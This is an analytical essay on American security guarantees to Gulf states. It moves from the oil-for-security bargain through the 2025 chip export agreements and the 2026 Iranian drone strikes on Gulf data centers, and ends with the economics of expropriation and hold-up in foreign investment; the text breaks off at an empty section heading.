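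Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Just over a week earlier, the State Department's spokeswoman had said that the United States had no defense treaty with Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush nonetheless sent troops to Saudi Arabia within days of the invasion and led a coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. But the occupation had lasted nearly seven months, and retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwait's oil wells.

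Oil was one of several motives for the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had annexed Kuwait, a member of the United Nations, and the Soviet Union, then in its last years, did not block a response. But the size of that response is hard to explain without oil, because Iraqi troops in Kuwait were close to the main Saudi fields. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, and its allies reimbursed most of it, including roughly $16 billion each from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

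On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field. The attack stopped production of about 5.7 million barrels a day, half the kingdom's output and around 5% of the world's supply. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it.

President Donald Trump said the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not the United States. His government imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent air defenses and a few thousand troops to the kingdom, but announced no retaliatory military strike. Oil prices jumped about 15% in a day and fell back within weeks as Saudi Arabia repaired the damage.

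Saudi leaders had reason to doubt the guarantee, because the attacker had faced few consequences for the most damaging strike ever on their oil industry. The troops and air defenses can also be seen as a guarantee that held, since no second attack on that scale followed that year.

### Whether the bargain existed and was worth its price

In *Oilcraft*, the political scientist Robert Vitalis rejects the usual view that an oil-for-security deal underlies American relations with Saudi Arabia. He argues that oil is a commodity like any other and that the Saudi monarchy doesn't guarantee its flow, make it cheap or steady its price, according to New Books Network's "Robert Vitalis, *Oilcraft*." He also thinks the effects of the 1973 embargo are much exaggerated, because oil trades on a world market and a buyer cut off by one seller can turn to others.

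The record of 1945 supports Vitalis on the deal's supposed origin, but his claim that American forces do not protect the flow of oil, which the Cato Institute summarises, needs different evidence. Governments can come to depend on an exchange they never agreed at a single meeting, and by the 1980s both governments were behaving as if they had a deal. State Department historians also disagree with Vitalis about the embargo, writing in *Sources for Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume E–9, Part 2* that its success "fundamentally altered" the strategic situation.

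Eugene Gholz and Daryl Press accept that the United States has an interest in Gulf oil but doubt that protecting it requires many troops there. In *Protecting "The Prize"* (2010), they argue that the oil market absorbs most disruptions because other producers pump more, companies and governments draw on their stocks, and ships take new routes. They make exceptions for a few larger dangers, such as one state conquering much of the region's oil. The 2019 attack on Abqaiq fits their argument well, because supply recovered without an American counterattack, while Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait comes closer to one of these exceptions.

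Charles Glaser and Rosemary Kelanic put more weight on cost. In their edited volume *Crude Strategy* (2016) and related work, they ask whether the benefits still justify the forces that Washington maintains for the Gulf. They favor larger emergency reserves and lower oil consumption, which would reduce the harm from a supply disruption and could eventually allow the United States to end its commitment.

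Defenders of the commitment reply that it helped produce the calm periods. Joshua Rovner and Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2014 that an outside power can stabilise the Gulf with a modest force, and that the region became more dangerous after Britain withdrew in 1971 and left a gap. The defenders' claim is hard to test because a war that deterrence prevented leaves no record. The United States is now a net exporter of oil, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that it still relies on Gulf supplies to stabilise the world price and therefore the price its own drivers pay.

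The scholars mostly judge whether providing protection was worthwhile for the United States. Their doubts are a risk for Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, because each argument that Washington could manage without Gulf oil is also a reason for it to do less the next time someone attacks them.

### When the guarantor used force

The circumstances of each attack are a better guide to when Washington fought than the wording of its promises. The United States went to war on Kuwait's behalf after Iraq invaded in 1990, although the two countries had no defense treaty. When Saudi Arabia was attacked in 2019, after nearly 70 years of presidential assurances, Washington imposed sanctions on Iran and sent air defenses. The circumstances can only suggest what matters, because there are so few cases and several things changed at once in them.

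A guarantor is more likely to fight if an enemy could capture the asset and keep it. Without intervention, Iraq would have gained lasting control of Kuwait's oil. The attackers at Abqaiq captured nothing, and engineers repaired most of the damage within weeks. A guarantor has less reason to go to war over an asset that can be repaired quickly or that it can replace from elsewhere.

How damaging a war is expected to be also matters. In 1991, Iraq's army stood in open desert, and the coalition could defeat it without invading all of Iraq. In 2019, Iran denied responsibility for the attack on Saudi oil plants and could have struck back at tankers, oil plants and American bases across the region. The United States did risk a clash with Iran in 1987, but it limited its mission to escorting ships.

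Clients can make it easier for a guarantor to protect them or riskier to refuse. In 1990, Saudi Arabia provided ports and airfields and paid a large part of the cost. In 1987, Kuwait could turn to the Soviet Union instead, and the prospect of a Soviet naval role in the Gulf helped persuade Washington to protect it. A client with no other protector, or with nothing the guarantor needs at the time, has to rely on goodwill.

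Finally, military protection works only against threats from someone other than the guarantor. American forces defended oil fields and tankers in and around the Gulf, but they could not protect Saudi Arabia's securities in New York from the US government, which had the power to freeze them. An owner whose asset lies inside the guarantor's territory needs limits on what the guarantor may do, and a promise of military protection does not provide them.

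## Chips for capital and the test of the 2026 war

By 2025 the Gulf states wanted advanced chips from Washington as well as military protection. In agreements that year, Washington offered access to chips in return for investment and security controls. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers in the UAE. The attacks provided the first real evidence of how well American protection covers computing infrastructure.

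### What the 2025 agreements contain

President Trump announced the UAE agreement in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) gives the terms in four short paragraphs. The United States would help launch a one-gigawatt data center as the first part of a five-gigawatt campus, which would have to meet American security standards. The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and a working group would monitor progress. The text contains no number of chips, no sum of money and no penalty for breaking a promise.

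It also omits the best-known term, the UAE's promise to match its own data centers with American ones, which comes from the White House's summary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, reported in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments. In May 2025, the UAE's ambassador used the looser phrase "dual investments" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025).

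Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Neither government's summary includes those figures. An unnamed source told The National (2025) only that approved Emirati companies would get the chips they needed. In the same article, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation estimated that the full campus could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five years of imports at the rate Reuters reported.

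Saudi Arabia made its agreement in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The White House announced a memorandum of understanding on AI and said the kingdom had raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That sum covers the whole economy, and the White House's summary includes no requirement that Saudi Arabia match its own data centers with American ones.

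The security conditions are mostly secret. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the first large approvals for G42 and HUMAIN that November, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that it did not list. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish them. The UAE has made one control public. Its embassy says G42 is testing a system that tracks the work on its chips and lets American officials check in real time who is using them.

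Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system voluntary. If so, G42 could presumably switch it off without breaking a rule, but that would be unwise because the company needs US approval for its next chips.

### How export licences enforce the bargain

No court can make either government keep these promises. Washington can enforce its side of the bargain because it controls chip exports.

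The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). The UAE needed licences too. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus.

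The older licence requirement still applied to the Gulf states after the diffusion rule was dropped, so G42 and HUMAIN needed the approvals of November 2025. These let each company buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

In July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from the group of countries under that requirement, but kept a separate requirement for chips sent there and exempted certain buyers. The table shows the position in December 2026.

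| Buyer | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, for use in the UAE | No licence needed; no end date |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless BIS approves them for the list |
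| HUMAIN | Licence needed; up to 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 |

The exemption applies only if everyone who will use the chips is also on the approved list, according to the Federal Register notice. G42 therefore can't import chips without a licence and then rent them to customers who aren't on the list. Although MGX owns part of Anthropic, Anthropic is not on the list of American companies.

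The rule does not make chip exports depend on Emirati investment. If the UAE stopped funding American data centers, its government agencies could keep importing chips until BIS changed the rule. The expiry date for G42 gives Washington a regular occasion to ask what it has received. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote that it was unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls. That is a fair complaint about the July rule, because the matching investments the rule cited had been promised more than a year earlier.

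BIS can tighten access as quickly as it loosened it. American law exempts these rules from the usual public notice and delay, and the July rule took effect four days before its formal publication. A stricter rule followed in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the diffusion rule, but it requires a licence for chips going to any data center in the world that supplies large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media.

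The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, a tiny part of a gigawatt campus. An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could lose their favorable export status, which the UAE had held for only four months.

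### Chips delivered and sites under construction

Deliveries have been slower than the announcements implied. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the ambassador confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE but did not say how many.

When Al Otaiba described the campus in May 2025, the plan was to have 200 megawatts running in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE was still expected that year. The UAE Embassy gives a 2026 target of 500 megawatts for the whole campus, which may include buildings outside Stargate.

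Heim's estimate works out at two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, and the 35,000 that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 would use about a third of that power. Before July 2026, using the rest would have required further licences for G42 or chips owned by American tenants.

The Saudi plans are further from completion. In November 2025, HUMAIN announced plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips and a data center of roughly 500 megawatts with xAI as its first customer, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. That one site would have slightly more capacity than all the data centers in Saudi Arabia had in early 2026. The approval for 35,000 chips covers under 6% of the 600,000. HUMAIN will need many more licences, and Washington could reconsider at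 each one.

### The security pledges to Qatar and Saudi Arabia

The United States also made new defense promises to Gulf states in late 2025. On 1 October, three weeks after Israel bombed a building in Doha to kill Hamas leaders, the White House released an executive order on Qatar. The order commits the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to US peace and security, and to respond with measures that may include military force.

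The executive order instructs the president's own government. The Senate did not vote on it, Qatar cannot enforce it, and any president can revoke it. It is more specific than the letter President Truman sent to the Saudi king in 1950, but hardly stronger legally.

The Saudi promise came on 18 November, in a Strategic Defense Agreement that President Trump and the crown prince signed in Washington. The White House released a summary rather than the text. The summary describes easier access for American defense companies, Saudi payments towards American costs and a stronger deterrent in the region. It mentions no duty to go to war if someone attacks the kingdom, and the Senate has not ratified the agreement as a treaty.

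Neither promise mentions compute. The words "critical infrastructure" in the Qatari order could cover a data center, but also a gas terminal or an airport. In the Saudi case, the timing suggests a possible link between defense and compute. The two governments announced the defense agreement and the AI memorandum on the same day, and Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the chip approvals a day later. The White House's summary lists the defense agreement and the memorandum separately and does not make either depend on the other, though the governments may have negotiated them as one package.

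The clearest official link between chips and defense is in the July 2026 rule for the UAE. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also gives the Emirati government easier access to American military goods and removes restrictions on support for its drone programs. The UAE thus received chips and military equipment partly in return for military help, but no promise that anyone would defend the buildings that house the chips.

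### The strikes of 1 March 2026

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the second day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. The drone attack was the first use of weapons of this kind against a public cloud.

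All three sites went offline. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centers outside the conflict area.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This seems to conflict with RUSI's account, in which only debris hit Bahrain. The US military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but RUSI's Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these particular buildings held any of it. They suggest Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and use up its enemies' air-defense missiles.

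After the attacks, another Iranian agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Several of these companies are partners in the Gulf's largest AI projects.

The law of war gives data centers uncertain protection. An attacker may not target one that serves only civilians, but an attack can be lawful if a military also uses the data center and the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each one's work runs, so an attacker can't reliably tell which data centers a military uses. A Gulf state that wins American military customers for its data centers therefore weakens the buildings' legal protection.

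Investors reacted less sharply than the headlines suggested they would. Only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers had been affected by mid-March, and operators had rerouted the main workloads, according to the research firm DC Byte in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). Amazon's share price rose after the attacks. Some analysts expected customers to pay for storage in more places, raising cloud companies' revenue. One private-equity manager saw more interest in European data centers.

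Building in the Gulf became more expensive. DC Byte expected the disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz to raise costs for about two gigawatts of capacity under development. Insurance adds to the cost, because ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage and owners have to buy that cover separately. A fund that can wait decades can bear the risk itself, but lenders usually require insurance from a developer that borrows against the building.

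### Soliman's case that the Gulf's plans survived

In May 2026 Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran had failed. He argued that the Gulf's case rests on capital, energy and geography, and that the war changed none of them. Gulf governments can invest $30 billion to $50 billion in a single gigawatt and wait decades for a return. The region has cheap power and is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A request from India can be answered in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast.

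Soliman adds that threats often make governments invest more in a strategic industry, and cites Ukraine's arms makers, South Korea's industrial program of the 1970s and Taiwan's chip factories. Of the three, only Ukraine's industry grew under bombardment, and the country needed its weapons to survive. But the owner of a cloud data center can build the next one elsewhere.

Soliman's evidence on defense is a count of Iranian attacks up to 6 May.

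| Weapon | Launched | Impacts | Share that did not hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 93% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 95% |

Soliman treats the last column as an interception rate and concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible". The column may overstate the defenders' success, because missiles and drones that failed or fell in the sea would also count as misses. Even so, stopping around 19 in 20 weapons is a strong performance for any air defense.

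But the other 403 weapons landed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that a data center depends on cooling units, generators and gas turbines that stand in the open, and that losing some of the coolers can shut the whole site. In March, two direct hits and some debris put three sites offline.

By Soliman's own figures, a determined attacker would need few drones to hit a target. If each drone has the same 4.9% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* drones reaches its target is 1 − 0.951ⁿ. That is about even for 14 drones and about 95% for 60, which is roughly 1% of the number Iran launched. A heavily defended campus would stop more drones than the average target, and a drone that gets through may miss the coolers. But a defense that protects a city reasonably well can still leave one valuable building badly exposed.

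The type of site also matters. Amazon's customers could move much of their work elsewhere, but a large training run is harder to move, and the Abu Dhabi campus will concentrate up to five gigawatts in one place. Soliman accepts much of this, and his remedies include spreading capacity across several sites, hardening them, installing spare power and cooling, and giving compute the same air defense priority as energy plants. Spreading capacity out would make it less useful for the largest training runs.

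Since the strikes, the large builders have kept to their plans, at least in public. Brookfield, a Canada-based asset manager with a large American business, confirmed that its $20 billion data-center partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority would go ahead. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though Nvidia sells the chips and so had a commercial interest in saying this. The American cloud companies mostly kept quiet, and Soliman found some of them waiting to see how the war would end. They can wait because the Gulf state supplies the capital in many projects.

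There is less evidence that anyone has made the sites harder to hit. At a conference in November, officials and technology executives were still arguing that the UAE should plan power, security and system design together from the start, according to TradeArabia's *UAE’s AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'*. The danger also remains. On 26 November the UAE condemned an attempted attack by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, on several areas of Saudi Arabia.

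MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) reported that a warning from President Trump to companies that build abroad had added to the risks for $153 billion of planned projects in the region. However, local opposition to data centers in the United States encourages companies to build elsewhere, and AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes how Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for the capacity that Americans don't want nearby. Soliman's judgement that the plans would survive has held up so far, though the first large sites have not yet been attacked.

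### Whether this is oil for security again

Commentators in the region have noticed the resemblance between trading chips for capital and trading oil for security. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that Washington no longer measures the Gulf's importance only in oil, shipping lanes and bases. But the two exchanges differ in what each side provides and how quickly each can stop providing it.

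| | Oil for security | Chips for capital |
|---|---|---|
| What the Gulf state gives | Oil, arms purchases, loans | Investment in American data centers, military cooperation |
| What Washington gives | Weapons and an expectation of defense | Permission to buy chips |
| How fast the Gulf state can stop | Within days, by halting exports | At once for new money; months for money already in buildings |
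| How fast Washington can stop | At once, by declining to fight | At once for new chips; chips already delivered stay |

Under the oil bargain, a Gulf state such as Saudi Arabia could find out whether Washington would keep its promise of defense only when someone attacked. The UAE can see whether chips arrive, so it can tell early whether the exchange is working and hold back its next investment if it isn't. Washington can monitor the investments in the same way. This makes the chip bargain easier to enforce step by step, though it also gives each side frequent chances to quarrel.

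The comparison with oil-for-security deals is weakest on protection. American forces were defending the Gulf long before anyone built an AI campus there, and President Carter's 1980 promise concerned its oil. The 2025 agreements gave the United States another reason to care about the region but no new duty to defend it. Iran can destroy a data center but cannot seize it, so an attack would be more like the 2019 attack on Abqaiq than Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the United States went to war only over Kuwait.

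The March strikes are evidence against the idea that an American company's presence might still protect a site because enemies would fear to hit it. Iran chose Amazon's buildings, and Tasnim's list consisted of American names. RUSI notes that Chinese companies such as Alibaba also have data centers in the region, but that hitting an American company has the added benefit for Iran of hurting the US stock market. However, the United States was already at war with Iran, so the strikes can't show whether Iran would have dared to hit Amazon in peacetime, when doing so might have brought America into a war.

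The 2026 war does show that a protector can endanger its client. The United States and Israel began the war, and Iran responded by attacking Gulf states that host American forces and companies. Computing capacity in the United States is a partial hedge against this risk, and Semafor has reported that G42 built four times as much capacity there as in the UAE. But that puts more of G42's computing under the jurisdiction of the government that licenses its chips.

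The 1987 tanker escorts, which Kuwait obtained by putting its ships under the American flag, are a closer parallel than the oil bargain as a whole. G42 faces a similar choice before its exemption expires in April 2027. Becoming an American company would secure its access to chips, but BIS has not offered military protection in return. The change would also make G42, which owns the Gulf's largest AI campus, the kind of company on Tasnim's list.

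## How bargaining power shifts once the money is spent

Military protection does not help an investor when the host state changes the terms of a deal after the investor has built. Before construction, the investor can still take its money elsewhere, so governments offer it cheap land, tax relief and quick permits. Once the buildings are up, it can't move them. The host can then raise taxes, demand a share of the company or take all of it. The investor will accept much worse terms before it abandons the project.

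Economists call this a hold-up problem, which arises whenever one party has to spend first and the other can renegotiate afterwards. The American economist Raymond Vernon described this problem between multinational companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called the result the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004) that, in Vernon's account, the company's assets gradually become hostages. Local firms also learn the business, so the host needs the foreigner less, and large profits sent abroad make the original terms look too generous.

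Vernon's model fits mines and oil fields much better than factories. Eden and colleagues review studies in which manufacturers, especially high-technology ones, kept their bargaining power for years because the host wanted their next product. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained power after they arrived, as local suppliers came to depend on them. A data center resembles both a mine and a factory in part, because the building can't be moved but the chips need replacing with newer ones from abroad.

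### Britain's purchase of Anglo-Persian

In 1914, Britain did with oil roughly what a Gulf state might want to do with compute. Its navy was switching from coal, which Britain had plenty of, to imported oil. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company held a 60-year concession in Persia (now Iran), dating from 1901, that gave the Persian government 16% of the profits.

The British government put £2.2 million into the company. This bought 2,001,000 of the 4,000,000 votes, just over 50%, according to an official memorandum in Qatar Digital Library's *File 3877/1912 Pt 1 ‘Turkey in Asia’*. Later accounts often give 51%, and Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* gives 53%.

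The Spectator (1914) reported that, besides the votes, the government got two directors who could veto any decision of the board, and the navy got a confidential contract to buy fuel at favorable prices for a term of years. *Persian Oilfields* (Papers Past) reports that Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament the deal would keep Shell from taking over the company and let the government control what it paid for fuel. Britain thus had a right to buy the company's output as well as ownership, and no Gulf investor has announced such a right for its data centers abroad.

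The oil reached the navy in both world wars, but Britain used troops to protect the supply. When Bakhtiari tribesmen attacked the pipeline in the First World War, Britain raised the South Persia Rifles to guard its oil interests. The company blamed the Persian government for the damage and withheld the royalties it owed the government. In 1941 British and Soviet forces occupied the country.

Iran had good reason to resent the terms. Its royalties for 1931 came to £366,782, while the company paid Britain nearly £1 million in tax. Iran cancelled the concession in 1932 but accepted a new one a year later, which was to last 60 years and took away its right to annul the agreement. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, between 1912 and 1951 the company paid Iran £118 million for its oil and the British government £224 million in dividends and tax.

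The American owners of Aramco, the oil company in Saudi Arabia, agreed to split profits equally with the kingdom, and the news strengthened the opposition in Iran. Iran's parliament nationalised the country's oil industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mosaddegh became prime minister the next month. Britain went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. The judges accepted Iran's argument that the concession was a contract with a company and not a treaty with Britain.

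Iran now had the wells and the world's largest refinery, but few tankers and hardly any buyers. The company withdrew its British staff, and the other big oil companies refused to take Iranian oil. In August 1953, American and British intelligence agencies helped overthrow Mosaddegh.

Under the 1954 settlement, Iran formally kept its oil, while a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry and shared the profits equally with the government. Anglo-Iranian, as the company was by then called, had once owned the whole business. It now received 40% of the consortium, American companies received another 40%, and Shell and a French company took the rest.

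Britain's bargain therefore did become obsolete, but only after 37 years, and the threat of force probably explains much of the delay. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) argues that until the late 1960s the American, British and French armies protected oil companies in countries whose own institutions did not. Abu Dhabi cannot send troops or organize a coup to protect its investment in Texas, so that investment depends on American law and on what Washington stands to lose.

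### How Saudi Arabia bought Aramco

The Saudi government took over a bigger oil company with far less disruption because it bought Aramco in stages. It acquired 25% from the four American owners in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974 and completed the purchase by 1980. The owners received compensation, continued to supply managers and engineers, and bought much of the oil.

Bargaining power had shifted in Saudi Arabia too. Iraq and Libya had just nationalised foreign oil companies outright, so Aramco's American owners could see what might happen if they refused to sell. But Saudi Arabia let them keep part of the business while its own staff learned to run it. Unlike Mosaddegh's government in Iran, which had to replace the British at once, it could keep exporting oil without replacing the Americans overnight.

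### When governments nationalised oil

*Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines what usually leads governments to nationalise, using oil nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006. It extends an older dataset by Stephen Kobrin and compares the timing of nationalisations with how far the oil price stood from its long-run trend and how strong each country's political institutions were. An earlier version, whose data ended in 2002, contained 73 nationalisations.

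They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil was expensive and when leaders faced few constraints. Some countries might be more inclined to nationalise because of their history or ideology, which could have produced a false link, so the researchers also compared each country with itself over time and found that both effects remained.

A government that wants more money when oil prices rise could write a tax that rises with them and keep an efficient foreign company at work. But the three explain in their summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that such a tax needs someone to enforce it. The government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the company can rely only on the government's interest in future production. When the price is high enough, the oil available now is worth more to the government than future production.

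Nationalising often proved expensive. *Expropriations, political risk and the business cycle* links the nationalisations in Algeria in 2006 and Venezuela in 2007 to lasting falls in oil output and higher borrowing risk for the state. Using data on when countries set up national oil companies, Mahdavi (2014) found that nationalisation was most common when oil prices were high and leaders faced few constraints.

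Governments nonetheless seized only a small share of foreign companies. Toews and Troya-Martinez cite Kobrin's finding that governments in developing countries expropriated fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms between 1960 and 1976. By another estimate, they took about 20% of foreign investment by value without compensation between 1956 and 1972. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that governments mostly took large assets, and a gigawatt data center is a very large asset.

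The economist Thomas Andersson raises a more serious objection to Vernon. Practically all countries stopped nationalising within about five years of the mid-1970s, even though hosts should have become steadily better able to run the businesses themselves. Oil was still expensive when the decline began, so cheaper oil can't fully explain it. Some governments may have run out of large foreign companies to nationalise, and others had learned to get what they wanted through taxes and regulation.

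Companies also began to hold back money and production so that the host always had more to gain by waiting. Toews and Troya-Martinez examined 3,494 oil and gas sites belonging to seven large companies. Projects that began production between 1975 and 1999 took about two years longer to reach two thirds of their output in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The gap appeared only after 1968, when nationalisation became a real danger.

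### When seizure pays

A host gains from seizing an asset if what it can use is worth more than everything it loses by taking it:

*u* × *K*(*t*) > *V*(*t*) + *P*

*K*(*t*) is the asset's remaining value after *t* years, and *u* is the share of that value the host can use without the owner and its suppliers. *V*(*t*) is the present value of the payments, investment and supplies the host would have received had it left the owner alone. *P* stands for penalties such as sanctions or compensation. To avoid counting the same loss twice, replacement parts for the existing machines are included in *u* and the next generation of chips in *V*.

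The idea behind *u* comes from *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982). In its model, a host can seize a foreign company's plant and equipment but not its technical knowledge, organisation or access to markets. After a seizure, the managers leave and output falls. Companies know this and invest only up to the point where the host would still rather keep them. Seizures therefore never happen in the basic model, but the fear of them keeps investment too low.

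A heavier penalty for cheating investors can benefit the host. When many investors are competing to enter a country, they invest more if they know that its government would suffer for cheating them. Eaton and Gersovitz found that a heavier penalty can instead hurt the host when the investor is a monopolist. This exception matters for AI chips because very few suppliers sell the best ones.

Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall extended the reasoning to a relationship with no fixed end. In their 1994 model, as described in Christensen's *Democracy and Expropriations* (2010), a host that seizes the investor's assets loses all later investment. Under the best contract that needs no court, investment starts small and grows gradually while the host's share of the income rises. The investor tries to keep *V* above *u* × *K* at every stage. Building a campus in phases does this, as long as the host values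 the later phases and the investor could really cancel them.

Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, with $26 billion spent on chips and $14 billion on buildings, power and cooling. The total is realistic because it is in the middle of Soliman's range of $30 billion to $50 billion, and Epoch AI's estimate for the Texas campus near Abilene works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. The split is an assumption. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years and the rest over twenty, the host's gain before any losses would be as follows, in billions of dollars.

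| Years after opening | Chips | Structures | Total | Gain if *u* is 0.9 | Gain if *u* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 13.3 | 34.1 | 30.7 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 2.1 |

If leaving the owner alone is worth $1 billion a year to the host for the next ten years, the total is worth about $6.1 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. After three years, a host with a *u* of 0.2 would lose by seizing the site, because it would gain only $4.5 billion. A host with a *u* of 0.9 would profit unless the penalty came to about $14 billion or more.

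The result also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in office. A ruler who expects to lose office in two years would count only about $1.7 billion of those future benefits, and might seize the site even with a *u* of 0.2. Similarly, Christensen predicted that more political competition can at first raise the risk of seizure, because it shortens a leader's time horizon before it makes the leader answerable to voters. He found support for this in data on mining and oil in 27 developing countries.

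Companies and investors disagree about how long chips keep their value. In 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry argued that the big technology companies were overstating these lives, since new Nvidia chips arrive every two to three years. The example site would be worth $24.9 billion after three years with a six-year life, and $11.9 billion with a three-year life. Using either figure changes the result less than lowering *u* from 0.9 to 0.2.

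These are accounting lives, though, and a chip's market value may not fall in a straight line. Older chips can still run models for users after they stop being useful for training the best ones, and their price might rise in a severe shortage. Compute would then resemble oil in Guriev and colleagues' study, and hosts would be most tempted to seize data centers during a shortage, when the owners would especially need them.

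### Gulf hosts and American suppliers

An American-owned data center in the Gulf looks fairly safe from seizure by the host government. A government that seized one could expect to lose its chip licences, the manufacturer's support and probably the tenants. Empty buildings and generators would keep some value, but a hall designed for AI chips is worth much less if the country can't import new ones.

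A *u* of 0.2 may still be too low for the first months. The chips would still work right after a seizure, and Abu Dhabi's G42 already has engineers who run such machines. The loss would grow as parts failed and rivals moved to newer models. A government that needed a lot of compute for a short emergency could find seizure worthwhile even though it would ruin the site within a few years. A Chinese supplier willing to restock the building with chips would also raise *u*.

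Vernon's model also assumes that the foreigner sinks the money, but Gulf states supply the capital for many of the projects, and G42 is building Stargate UAE itself. The host is then the side exposed to hold-up. Abu Dhabi has paid for land, power plants and data halls that it can't move, and it can't fill the halls with chips without American approval. Washington can ask for something more at each approval. Oil companies made hosts in risky countries wait for investment, while the United States makes the host wait for chips after the host has already spent its own money.

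### The United States as host

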